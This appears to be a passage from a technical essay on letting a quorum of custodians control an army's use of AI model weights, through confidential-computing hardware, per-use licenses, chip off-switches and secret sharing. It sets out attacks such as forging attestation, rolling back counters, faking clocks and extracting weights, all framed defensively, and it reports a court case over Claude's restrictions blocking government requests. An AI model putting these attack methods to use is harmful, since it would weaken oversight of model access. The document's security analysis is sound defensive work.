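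The measurements tie the data key to one exact program. If the army adds an instruction that saves the weights to a disk, the program's hash changes and the key service doesn't send the key. NVIDIA's GPUs also have a developer mode that leaves performance counters open, which can reveal what a GPU is doing. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA (2025).

Ending the run is harder to enforce. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Once the program has the data key, it needs no further approval, and the army decides when to shut down the machine. The approved program would have to stop itself after three days, using an expiry date or a counter that the army can't reset.

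### Approving the code as well as the decryption

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties. The model's owner decides which measurements are acceptable. A key-release authority holds the keys and applies the owner's rules. The platform operator runs the machines but should never see the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory. In the quorum example, the company is the owner, the army is the platform operator, and the nine custodians would be the key-release authority. NVIDIA warns that its design doesn't protect against a compromised administrator at that authority. A quorum reduces this risk because an attacker would have to corrupt five custodians instead of one administrator.

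The custodians must approve the list of acceptable measurements themselves rather than leave it to the company. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program keeps the weights secret. If the list includes the measurement of a program that copies the weights to an ordinary disk, the hardware will protect that program while it leaks the model. NVIDIA's design doesn't cover malicious software from the model's provider. Each time the custodians approve an unlock, they are therefore also approving the exact code that receives the key.

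The custodians also have to release the key without letting anyone else assemble it. Each custodian's computer could check the attestation independently, then encrypt its part of the joint decryption under the loading program's public key. The program would combine the five parts inside the TEE. If one of the army's ordinary servers combined them instead, the army would have the data key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend giving every party access to the program's source code. Their program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and works with many models, so the custodians might not have to review new code each time the company updates the weights. The company could still compile something slightly different from the source it published. One remedy is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source into exactly the same file. Each custodian can then build the program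 and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation.

The build tools could still add something harmful. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk about tools for building protected programs. The vendor's website delivered these tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them. If all nine custodians use the same altered compiler, they will all get the same wrong result. The guide recommends vetting the tools and including as little third-party software as possible.

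The standard advice to keep the encryption key with the model conflicts with requiring a quorum of custodians to unlock it. For models at SL4 and SL5, its two highest security levels, RAND recommends keeping the key inside the TEE that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service should run there too, so that an intruder can't trick an outside service into decrypting the weights. But if the whole key is in a TEE on the army's server, the army can restart the model without the custodians' approval. The custodians therefore have to keep their shares of the key elsewhere, though each could store a share in their own protective hardware.

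### What current accelerators protect

Researchers disagree about whether weights are encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Jain and colleagues describe them as plaintext behind access controls, both on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and on their successor, Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the weights on Blackwell as encrypted in GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes memory as unprotected on Hopper's H100 chip and encrypted on Blackwell's B100.

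Access controls are circuits that block reads from outside. The CPU and neighboring GPUs can't reach the protected part of the memory, and data can leave it only through a component that encrypts it first. Someone who gets around those circuits, for instance by probing the memory directly, finds plaintext, because the data there isn't encrypted.

For Hopper, the evidence favors Jain and colleagues. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 from IBM Research and Ohio State University, explains that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them.

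The best evidence for Blackwell is NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025. In them, NVIDIA specifies that traffic between the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, and its memory chips is encrypted. The entry for the B200, the data-center chip, has no such statement. The physical layout probably explains the difference. The RTX PRO's memory chips sit beside the processor on a circuit board, where someone could attach a probe to the connections, whereas the B200's memory is inside the same package as the processor.

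The B200 most likely holds plaintext behind access controls, as Hopper does. An omission doesn't prove that its memory is unencrypted, but neither paper that describes encrypted memory reports testing for it. *Confidential LLM Inference* covers experiments on the H100, because no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and explicitly assumed the security. NVIDIA's marketing adds to the confusion by describing one customer's model weights as "encrypted throughout active inference".

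All of these products encrypt the traffic between the CPU and GPU, but they differ in other ways:

| Hardware | Weights in accelerator memory | Links between GPUs | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 | Plaintext behind access controls | Unencrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell B200 | Probably plaintext behind access controls | Encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted on the way to and from memory | Not used in this mode | 1 GPU |
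| Rubin NVL72 rack | Protected, but NVIDIA doesn't specify encryption | Encrypted | 72 GPUs |

A protected group of eight B200s has about 1.46 TB of usable memory (183 GB each), so the 2 TB example model doesn't fit. The company could compress the model to one byte per weight, or the army could use a Rubin rack.

The custodians would have to take much of this on trust, because NVIDIA keeps most of the firmware and many design details secret. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how the H100's protection works from patents, driver code and the messages between components. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA, but were still unsure exactly what some parts do.

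### How much the protection slows a model down

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same server with eight B200 GPUs, first with the protection on and then with it off. With well-configured software and answers of about 2,000 tokens, the protection reduced a 229-billion-parameter model's tokens per second by about 3% on eight GPUs and about 1.5% on four. With 256-token answers on eight GPUs, the reduction was about 14%.

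The slowdown is much larger when the software is badly configured. On a single GPU, a standard serving program ran an 8-billion-parameter model 34% to 39% more slowly with the protection on. The GPU normally starts on the next token while the CPU is still reading the last one, but with the protection on, the software made the GPU wait. After Asad and Grunseid changed the software to remove this wait, the protection typically slowed a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU by about 1%.

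Sending work to the GPU is another cost. Encrypting each command adds about 12 microseconds, which is trivial once but not when software sends 185 commands for every step of a calculation:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In one test, this increased the time per step by half, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Combining many commands into one removes most of the delay. The arithmetic on the GPU itself runs at almost full speed.

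NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% with a larger model on the B300, a newer version of the B200. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in low figures, but its results are close to those of Asad and Grunseid. Encryption also slows loading. In one test, the link between CPU and GPU carried 3.5 GB per second with encryption and 51.6 GB per second without it. Even at the slower rate, filling a B200's memory would take less than a minute. Speed would therefore be a weak reason for an army to reject protective hardware.

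### A protected rack for training

Training slows down more, because the chips exchange much more data. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of just over 40 billion parameters on eight B200s and measured slowdowns of 11% and 13%. For one of the models, the slowdown rose to 24% when they used 1-byte instead of 2-byte numbers. They attribute all of these slowdowns to encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

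Eight GPUs are also too few for the example model, whose 16 TB training state is more than ten times the memory of eight B200s. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it is now in production. Its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them form a single security domain, which NVIDIA says keeps models and training data isolated while in use. The rack's 20.7 TB of accelerator memory could hold the training state and leave nearly 5 TB for intermediate results, so the company might be able to fine-tune the example model inside one rack.

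This could close a gap in the update procedure described earlier, in which the company receives version 1 in plaintext to make version 2. Five custodians would instead release version 1's data key to an attested training program. Version 2 would leave the rack only in encrypted form, as in the protected training run.

Original training runs need thousands of chips in many racks, and one rack's security domain doesn't automatically extend to the next. The programs in each rack would have to check the other racks' attestations and encrypt whatever they exchange. On Blackwell, confidential mode disables the fast direct path between a GPU's memory and the network, so data sent between racks has to go through the CPU. A newer standard for attaching devices to a TEE could let the data bypass the CPU, but Asad and Grunseid didn't have the hardware to test it.

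NVIDIA also offers an arrangement called confidential bare metal, which lets an AI developer control the whole machine and shut out the company that owns the data center. It doesn't help custodians who are worried about the developer, because the developer is then inside the protected area.

### What the hardware leaves out

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists several ways in which current accelerators fall short, including their reliance on the CPU. On Blackwell, the protection of the GPU's memory depends partly on a TEE on the CPU, where the weights are decrypted and then encrypted again before being sent to the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the accelerator would receive the data key directly and the CPU would only pass along files it couldn't read.

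A flaw in the CPU can therefore expose the weights even if the GPU works perfectly. Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers on security flaws in the protected virtual machines of AMD and Intel, most of them from 2024 or later. The chipmakers issue updates for such flaws, and the custodians would need to remove the outdated firmware from their approved list after each update.

Approved operations can also leak weights when combined. Suppose the custodians allow one operation that multiplies any inputs by a layer's weights and another that sends results to the user. The two-by-two layer from earlier has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4). Inputs of 1 and 0 produce 2 and 1, which is the first column of weights. Inputs of 0 and 1 produce 3 and 4, the second column. Running the model requires both operations, but a user who can choose a layer's inputs and read its outputs can extract the entire layer.

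Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The accelerator could run only large, combined operations that someone has checked for leaks, both individually and together. The custodians would then approve something closer to "text in, text out" than to a set of separate operations. Alternatively, the accelerator could attest the whole sequence of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the CPU. Chips take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to press manufacturers for such features while the designs can still change.

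The draft also calls for protection against tampering around the processor and its memory, where the data is in plaintext. Manufacturers do not guarantee this much protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's GPUs should withstand basic physical attacks, such as attaching a recording device to the link between CPU and GPU, but not sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues note that opening a chip's package to reach the memory is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

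### When the operator owns the machines

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker with less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the machines can defeat the attestation of leading products.

This is a limited worry for a company that rents GPUs from a large cloud provider, because the provider guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the servers. In the quorum example, the army that guards the servers is also the party suspected of tampering. It can take its time dismantling a server, buy identical ones to practice on, and ruin a few chips in the process. The custodians see only a signed message from a building they may never have entered.

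The custodians also rely on that message to make a decision they can't reverse. If the army can forge one attestation, it can present an ordinary server as a TEE, receive the data key and keep the model for good.

Key holders can make such an attack harder by releasing keys only to specific chips in specific locations. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started checking whether machines are in secure locations. For a quorum, an independently owned data center like the one suggested earlier would serve the same purpose, especially if inspectors sealed the servers and made unannounced checks.

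With a TEE, stealing the weights takes more work than copying a file, even if the machines are in the army's own building. The army would probably need specialists and time alone with the machines. Military leadership can arrange both, but a lone officer may not have them.

### Drones and robots

A drone carries its weights out of the building, and an enemy may get hold of the drone. Its computer also differs from a server, because on many small devices the CPU and the accelerator share the same memory chips. The CPU's operating system may therefore be able to read whatever the accelerator is using.

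Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, tested this on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computing module for robots and similar machines. Using ordinary administrator rights and no security flaw, Naskar recovered every byte of the weights of three small models from the shared memory. The software had loaded the models without special protection, so the result applies to the default setup rather than the best protection such modules can offer. An army's drones would have that default setup if nobody designed them with a quorum in mind.

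Naskar proposes keeping the weights encrypted in the shared memory and decrypting them only inside the chip, using a small circuit between the memory and the accelerator. As in the four-bit example earlier, decryption combines the stored bits with a stream of random-looking bits. The circuit needs only the key and the data's address to compute this stream, so when the accelerator requests 64 bytes, the circuit computes the stream while the memory is still fetching them. The decrypted weights go straight into a small memory on the chip that the CPU can't read, and the circuit erases these weights before another program can use the accelerator.

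Naskar measured both times on three existing processors, then calculated how much of the full memory speed would remain:

| Processor | Fetching 64 bytes | Computing the stream | Speed if decryption waits for the data | Speed with Tessera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i9-12900H | 71.6 nanoseconds | 4.2 nanoseconds | 94.4% | 98.5% |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 43.2 nanoseconds | 16.8 nanoseconds | 72.0% | 98.5% |
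| Jetson AGX Orin | 38.7 nanoseconds | 12.1 nanoseconds | 76.2% | 98.5% |

Nobody has built the circuit yet, and the calculated speeds leave out some delays that occur in real memory. By those calculations, though, computing the stream was comfortably faster than fetching the data on all three processors.

The same idea might work for data-center GPUs, although Jain and colleagues consider the overhead of encrypting their memory prohibitive. Naskar estimates that a circuit handling 22.4 GB per second would occupy 0.04 square millimeters and use 0.09 watts. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2 TB per second, about 860 times as much, which scales to roughly 34 square millimeters and 77 watts. This is only a crude scaling from an older manufacturing process. It suggests that memory encryption is possible but would take considerable chip area and power.

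To deliver the model's key, Naskar gives each chip its own built-in private key. The developer encrypts the model's key under the matching public key, together with a fingerprint of the certificate used to sign the approved application. Only that chip can open the package, and it should use the model's key only for an application with the right signature. Custodians could take over this step and approve a separate package for each drone. They would need a reliable list of genuine chips, because the army could otherwise submit its own public key and open the package on an ordinary computer.

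A quorum needs a stricter signature check, because the package is tied to whoever signs the application rather than to one exact version of it. If the army holds the signing certificate, it can write and sign a program without the custodians' safeguards. Requiring the hash of an approved program would prevent this, but every software update would then need new packages for the whole fleet. The drone can also reuse its package each time it starts, so one approval covers every later flight unless the package expires.

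Tessera hides the weights but doesn't detect changes to them, which Naskar considers its most important gap. Someone who can write to the memory can flip a bit of an encrypted weight, and the same bit flips in the decrypted weight. An attacker who doesn't know the weights would mostly cause damage, but one with a leaked copy of the same model could calculate which bits to flip to replace chosen weights with others, perhaps from a version fine-tuned to ignore authorization.

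The design also doesn't cover attacks that open the chip or measure its power use, and a fleet offers many chances to try them. By the earlier formula for escaping copies, a 0.1% risk per drone gives about a 63% chance that at least one copy escapes from a fleet of a thousand. Different keys for each drone wouldn't reduce this risk, because every drone carries the same model. The army doesn't have to wait for a crash, since it can take a drone from the hangar and try another if the chip breaks.

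## Whether a new key for every use helps

The army needs the custodians' approval only once for a drone that can reuse its key package or a server that nobody switches off. A per-use key expires after one run, session or mission, so the army has to ask again for the next one.

### How much one approval should cover

Take an army that restarts its model four times a year, flies 200 missions, and sends the model 100,000 queries a day. The number of approvals depends heavily on what counts as a use:

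| Unit of use | What one approval covers | Quorum approvals per year | Individual signatures per year (five each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Everything until the service stops | 4 | 20 |
| Mission | One operation with a stated purpose | 200 | 1,000 |
| Session | A fixed period, here one day | 365 | 1,825 |
| Query | One prompt and its answer | 36.5 million | 182.5 million |

Approval at start-up takes custodians little time, but one approval may last for months. Human custodians could not approve every query. If the nine shared the work equally and spent ten seconds on each request, each would have 154 hours of work a day. They would have to let software sign for them, and the check on each query would then depend on the software's rules and whoever writes them.

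Missions and sessions are more realistic. A mission gives the custodians a purpose to judge, while a session is easier to enforce because the hardware only has to measure time. For a mission with a thousand drones, the army can put all the drones' requests in one list and the custodians can sign its hash, so they don't have to make a thousand separate decisions.

Frequent approvals also require custodians who answer quickly. If each of the nine has an independent 80% chance of responding within ten minutes, at least five will do so about 98% of the time. With daily sessions, the army would still have to wait longer about seven times a year.

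### One licensed run, step by step

Suppose the army has a server with a TEE, and the custodians have approved the program that will load the model. A run with a per-use key could work like this:

1. The program starts inside the TEE and generates a new pair of keys and a nonce, a random number meant to be used only once. It also reads a counter in the hardware, which stands at 41.
2. The army sends the custodians the nonce, the counter value and the program's public key, with an attestation covering all three. It adds the hash of the encrypted model file, a description of the task and the time when the run should end.
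3. Five custodians agree, and their computers jointly sign a license containing the nonce, the number 42, the file's hash, the task and the expiry time. They also jointly unwrap the data key and encrypt it under the program's public key.
4. The program verifies the signature and the expiry time, and checks that the nonce is its own. It then advances the counter to 42.
5. It compares the model file with the hash in the license, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
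6. At the expiry time, it stops the model and erases the weights, the data key and its own private key.

The program has to advance the counter before it decrypts anything. Otherwise the army could cut the power between the two steps and use the same license again. If the counter advances first, a power cut between the steps wastes the license, and the army has to request another.

Erasing the private key is as important as erasing the data key. The army can record the custodians' encrypted message on its way to the server, and anyone who later obtained the private key could decrypt the recording.

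The task is the hardest part of the license to enforce. The program can restrict the model to a list of drones, an area or a number of tokens, but it can't detect whether an order labeled as an exercise is really the start of a coup.

### A counter that can't go back and a clock the army can't set

If the server kept the counter in an ordinary file, the army could copy the whole disk while the counter was at 41, use license 42, and then restore the disk. The server would be back at 41 with the old nonce, and license 42 would work again. Encrypting the file wouldn't help, because the army can restore an encrypted file without reading it.

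*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives two ways to prevent such reuse. One is to store the counter in antifuses, tiny connections in a chip that a high voltage changes permanently. Each license uses up one antifuse, so the counter can't go back. Petrie estimates that 2,000 antifuses would last for five years of daily licenses. At 100,000 queries a day, licensing each query would use them up in 29 minutes, which is another reason not to do it. The voltage comes from outside the counter circuit and an attacker might disable it, so the program should confirm that the counter has moved before it continues.

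The other way is to generate a new 128-bit nonce for each license. Petrie puts the chance of repeating a nonce that already has a license at about 10⁻²⁵, even after trillions of licenses. The device doesn't have to store old licenses, because none of them will match the new nonce. But every restart needs a new license, and the army must be unable to save and later restore the program's memory.

The army can also get around the expiry time, because it controls the server's ordinary clock and can keep it set to the second day of the exercise forever. The program could request the time from an outside service and include a fresh nonce in each request, so that the army can't replay an old reply. That needs a connection, and the program would have to stop if no reply came.

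A device can also ration use instead of relying on the date. In Petrie's design, a chip has a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the power comes on. A valid license raises the allowance by a fixed amount, each operation lowers it by one, and the chip stops working when the allowance reaches zero. If only operations lowered the allowance, the army could leave the chips powered but idle and save the allowance for months. Counting clock cycles, whether or not the chip is busy, would prevent this.

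### One escaped copy defeats every later key

These precautions protect the license, but every license opens the same weights. If the army copies the plaintext on the twelfth day of a year of daily sessions, it doesn't need the remaining 353 licenses. The single-unlock argument still applies, and a new key each day only gives the army more chances to make the copy.

The custodians could go further and have the model re-encrypted under a new data key after every run. Like any change of keys, this protects against a thief who has the March key but can reach only the April file. It does not protect against an army that kept both the March key and the March file, or that kept the plaintext.

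Without hardware that confines the weights, per-use keys can make theft easier, because every new run releases a data key and creates new plaintext copies. A continuous service does this only a few times a year, although its plaintext stays in memory all the time.

Whether it is riskier to run a model continuously or load it afresh for each use depends on how leaks happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that each loading has a 0.01% chance of leaking the weights and each hour of running adds 0.001%. A service that runs all year with four loadings has about an 8% chance of a leak. Two hundred six-hour missions with a loading each have about a 3% chance, because the model runs for far fewer hours. If loading is ten times as risky, the chances become 9% for the year-round service and 19% for the missions. These figures cover only outside thieves, since an army that has decided to keep a copy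 needs only one unconfined run.

### Programs that run only once

Cryptographers have asked whether a program can limit its own use without a key or license. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum define a one-time program as one that a user can run on a single input of their choice. Whatever the user tries, they learn nothing about the program except that result.

A one-time program needs hardware that the user can't copy or reset, because software alone can't prevent a second run. The user can copy any software before running it, then run the copy on one input and the original on another. No encryption inside the program can stop this, because the copy includes everything the program needs to work.

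Goldwasser and colleagues show that the hardware can be very simple. Their one-time memory holds two keys, *k*₀ and *k*₁, and a marker bit that starts at 0. The user enters a 0 or a 1. If the marker is still 0, the device sets it to 1 and outputs the matching key. After that it returns only an error, so the user can never get the other key. The marker must be impossible to reset, but it doesn't have to be secret. The construction stays secure even if the device leaks everything it touches, as long as the key it never touched doesn't leak.

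The program itself builds on garbled circuits, a technique that Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s. A circuit consists of gates such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The programmer invents two random keys for each wire, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. For an AND gate with input keys A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁ and output keys C₀ and C₁, the programmer makes four locked boxes:

| Keys needed to open the box | What is inside |
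|---|---|
| A₀ and B₀ | C₀ |
| A₀ and B₁ | C₀ |
| A₁ and B₀ | C₀ |
| A₁ and B₁ | C₁ |

The boxes are in random order, and the keys look like random numbers. A user who wants to enter 1 and 0 gets A₁ from one memory device and B₀ from another. These open only the third box, which contains the key C₀ for the next gate. The user can't also try 1 and 1, because the second device will never release B₁. This process repeats through the circuit until the last gates give the result.

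For a quorum, this would be better than a per-use key because the army never has the weights in plaintext. They are part of a circuit that the army can evaluate once but can't read. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe *k*-time programs, which run on up to *k* inputs, so custodians could in principle approve a mission of 500 queries.

The cost rules it out for the example model. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the usual method takes at least 256 AND gates. If each gate needs four boxes of 16 bytes, one multiplication for each of the trillion parameters takes

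10¹² × 256 × 4 × 16 bytes ≈ 16 petabytes

This is 8,000 times the size of the weight file, and it covers only one token. The next token needs new boxes, because reusing the old ones would reveal more than one result. Newer kinds of garbled circuit are a few times smaller, which is nowhere near enough.

In 2013, Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila showed that quantum physics alone can't replace the memory devices for ordinary functions. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, but a user can still reuse a program stored in one. If an input always leads to the same output, reading that output leaves the rest of the state undisturbed. The user can then run the computation backward, recover the original program and try a different input. The researchers also showed that the one-time memory of 2008 is enough to make one-time versions of programs for quantum computers.

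Later work has found an exception for some functions with random outputs, since reading a random result does disturb the state. Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so the exception might matter one day, but no quantum computer is close to being able to run the example model.

The practical choice for now is a fully shielded processor with a counter that limits the number of runs. Goldwasser and colleagues considered and rejected this design. They thought such a processor was too complicated and expensive, and pointed out that leaking its secret key would destroy the security of the whole scheme. Chipmakers have since made shielded processors affordable as TEEs, but the cheap attack on attestation described in the previous section shows that the worry about leaked keys was justified.

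The options compare as follows:

| Method | What it stops | What still gets around it | What the custodians have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | A thief with the encrypted file but no key | Keeping the key or the plaintext | Everyone who has ever received the key |
| Fresh encryption for each use | A thief with an old key and only the new file | Keeping an old file with its key, or the plaintext | Everyone who receives the weights |
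| Per-use license enforced in a TEE | Copying the weights or running them again without approval | Physical attacks, or a leak in the approved program | The chip, its maker, the program, the counter and the clock |
| One-time program | A second run and any reading of the weights | Learning from the permitted outputs | The memory devices and whoever built the program |

Even the one-time program leaves the developer's copy in place, because somebody needs the weights in order to build the circuit.

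### Licenses for chips

An escaped copy would be much less useful if the army also needed permission to use its chips. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a signed license, which it can check without a network connection. The custodians would then control the computing as well as the weights.

Petrie earlier proposed doing this in firmware, using security hardware that chips already have. That would be the quickest version to introduce, but a skilled physical attack on one part of the chip might defeat it. Petrie's embedded off-switch, proposed in September 2025, spreads the check over thousands of small "security blocks" on each accelerator. Each block generates its own nonce, verifies its own license and controls a small but essential function, such as sending data left or right. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5% of an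 NVIDIA H100.

An attacker would have to disable nearly all the blocks without damaging the functions they control. If a specialist could bypass each block with 99.9% reliability, the chance of getting through all 10,000 would be only about one in 22,000. That calculation assumes the attacker must physically bypass each block separately. A flaw in the design might open all of them at once, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs on each chip. Petrie also suggests having a quorum control the signing key, because anyone who stole it could license every chip indefinitely.

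The off-switch is better suited to preventing large-scale unauthorized use than to stopping an army from running its private copy. Petrie's main security goal is to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from using more than 10,000 chips without authorization. Stopping a state that openly attacks its own chips is harder, and the design includes this only as an ambition. The example model needs about eight GPUs. An army might manage to unlock that many, or it could use older ones that have no security blocks.

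Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would check more than whether a chip has a license. A separate processor beside the accelerator, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would compare each job with rules that the parties have agreed on and can update. One rule could be that a particular model runs only with a current license from five custodians. Both this proposal and the embedded off-switch are designs for future hardware, so neither can protect a model on the accelerators that armies can buy now.

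### The Weight Custody Manifest

Licenses for models are closer to practical use. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside protective hardware, released a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. The standard is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines, which is also the army's position. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

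The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for releasing their key, including the acceptable versions of the serving software. Both the model's builder and a custodian sign it. A key broker then releases the key to the customer's server much as in the licensed run above, but with a single-use challenge instead of the nonce.

Authorization also has to be renewed regularly. If it lapses, the server must stop serving the model and erase its key. This requirement is the closest the standard comes to a per-use key, and it needs a reliable source of time. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

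Under the standard, a single custodian runs the key-release service. A quorum could take that role, with the nine custodians holding shares of both the signing key and the wrapping key. They would need to judge each renewal themselves, because if a broker renewed automatically whenever the measurements matched, they would have nothing to decide.

Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the server together as one ordinary program, with invented attestations and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests all pass, but they check the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The specification hasn't reached version 1.0.

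Pogorelec points out that even a finished version couldn't detect an attacker who signs attestations with a key extracted from the hardware. An army with such a key could pass every renewal check using a server that erases nothing.

### What the custodians gain

If the hardware does confine the weights, per-use keys let the custodians stop a model after approving it, which a single approval does not. Suppose a commander refuses to leave office after losing an election. If the custodians gave a single approval in January, they can only ask the army to switch the model off. With daily licenses, they can decline the next one, and the model stops within 24 hours. If the crisis begins at a random moment, the commander can keep using the model for an average of 12 hours under daily licenses, or about 15 days under monthly ones.

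The licenses also form a record that the army doesn't control. Each one contains the counter's next value, so if the custodians have signed numbers 1 to 41 and the hardware reports 43, somebody has used licenses the custodians don't know about. The record shows what the army said it wanted to do. The custodians would need logs from inside the TEE, agreed on in advance, to learn what it did. NVIDIA expects the parties to settle logging rules and permitted network connections together with the conditions for releasing the key.

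Some of this value remains even if the confinement is imperfect. An officer who wants to run the model alone must either request a license, which leaves a trace, or attack the hardware. Without expiring licenses, the officer could use a model that was already running.

The power to refuse works only if the army can't buy a similar model from another company that doesn't require a quorum. Otherwise, a commander who expects a refusal can switch suppliers beforehand.

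### The army's objection to depending on outsiders

An army has good reasons to dislike letting people outside its command stop its weapons. An enemy might kill the custodians, bribe them or cut their communications. If war reduced each custodian's chance of responding in time from 80% to 50%, the chance of at least five of the nine responding would fall from 98% to 50%.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War has given this objection some legal weight. The Department wanted Anthropic to relax contract terms that prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the Department excluded Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

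The law lets an agency exclude technology when there is a risk that someone will manipulate it to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. The D.C. Circuit found ample support for concluding that Claude posed such a risk. Restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from carrying out government users' requests. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

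The two judges in the majority didn't require a bad motive. They took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something, as the technology trade association CCIA explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article criticizing the ruling. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion through deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department considers unreasonable.

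The majority's reasoning applies to a quorum at least as well as it does to Claude's restrictions, although the case wasn't about encryption keys. Custodians who decline to sign a license openly deny use of the model, as the system is designed to let them do. The Department could cite this ruling to exclude a model with outside custodians.

The ruling may not last. In August, a federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Frazier, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.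 Military opinion isn't uniform either. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Even if the ruling stands, it concerns a supplier's restrictions that the Department didn't want. The law allows an agency to exclude a risky product but doesn't stop a country from putting its own army under a quorum. A legislature could require a quorum for every model that directs weapons, and choose custodians from the courts, the legislature and the military. The army would then depend on other parts of its own state instead of a company, and it couldn't escape the quorum by changing suppliers.

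Better engineering can meet part of the objection. Everyone knows the expiry time beforehand, so the shutdown isn't unexpected, and a drone whose license expires in the air can return to base on a simple autopilot. For interrupted communications, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, and emergency routes such as satellite links or carrying the nonces and licenses by hand. A device could also issue 30 nonces in advance, so the army can collect a month of daily licenses before a war.

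Each of these reserves weakens the check by the same amount. A license that lasts long enough for the army to restore its communications may also last long enough for a coup, and an army with 30 licenses in a safe can go a month without asking anyone for another.

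## Running a model without any party holding all the weights

Splitting the key gives the custodians a say only until the first unlock. They could split the weights instead, so that each custodian holds part of the model and does part of the arithmetic in every run. The army would then need their computers for each run, and if everyone followed the protocol, no run would leave a complete copy anywhere.

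### Two shares of a layer

Take the two-by-two layer again, with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) and inputs 5 and 1, and keep only the remainders after division by 17. The company fills a matrix A with random numbers, say (9, 14) and (6, 2), and gives it to one custodian. Another custodian gets B = W − A, whose rows are (10, 6) and (12, 2). Since W = A + B, they can work on the inputs separately:

Wx = Ax + Bx

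The holder of A gets 8 and 15, and the holder of B gets 5 and 11. The sums are 13 and 26, and 26 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17, so the outputs are 13 and 9, which is correct.

Neither custodian knows W, because for any W there is a B that fits this A. With nine custodians, the company could use eight random matrices and choose the ninth so that all nine add up to W. Even if eight custodians pooled their shares, they would learn nothing about the weights. But each share is as large as the model, so every custodian would need at least 2 TB of accelerator memory.

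### Why the custodians have to keep talking

Between matrix multiplications, a model applies nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a layer's output is −2 and the custodians hold shares of 5 and −7, which add up to −2 in ordinary arithmetic. ReLU should produce 0, but if each custodian applied it to their own share, they would get 5 and 0, which add up to 5.

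If the two parties told each other their shares, both would see the layer's real inputs and outputs, which can reveal its weights, as shown earlier. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) points out that an observer only has to collect enough runs. A layer with 16,384 inputs takes 16,384 independent sets of input values, but each token supplies one, so a single long document might be enough.

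Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids this by keeping the numbers between layers in shares too. The custodians then have to multiply a weight *w* by an input *x* when none of them knows either. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the usual method. Before the run, the parties receive shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*. They reveal only w − a and x − b, and use

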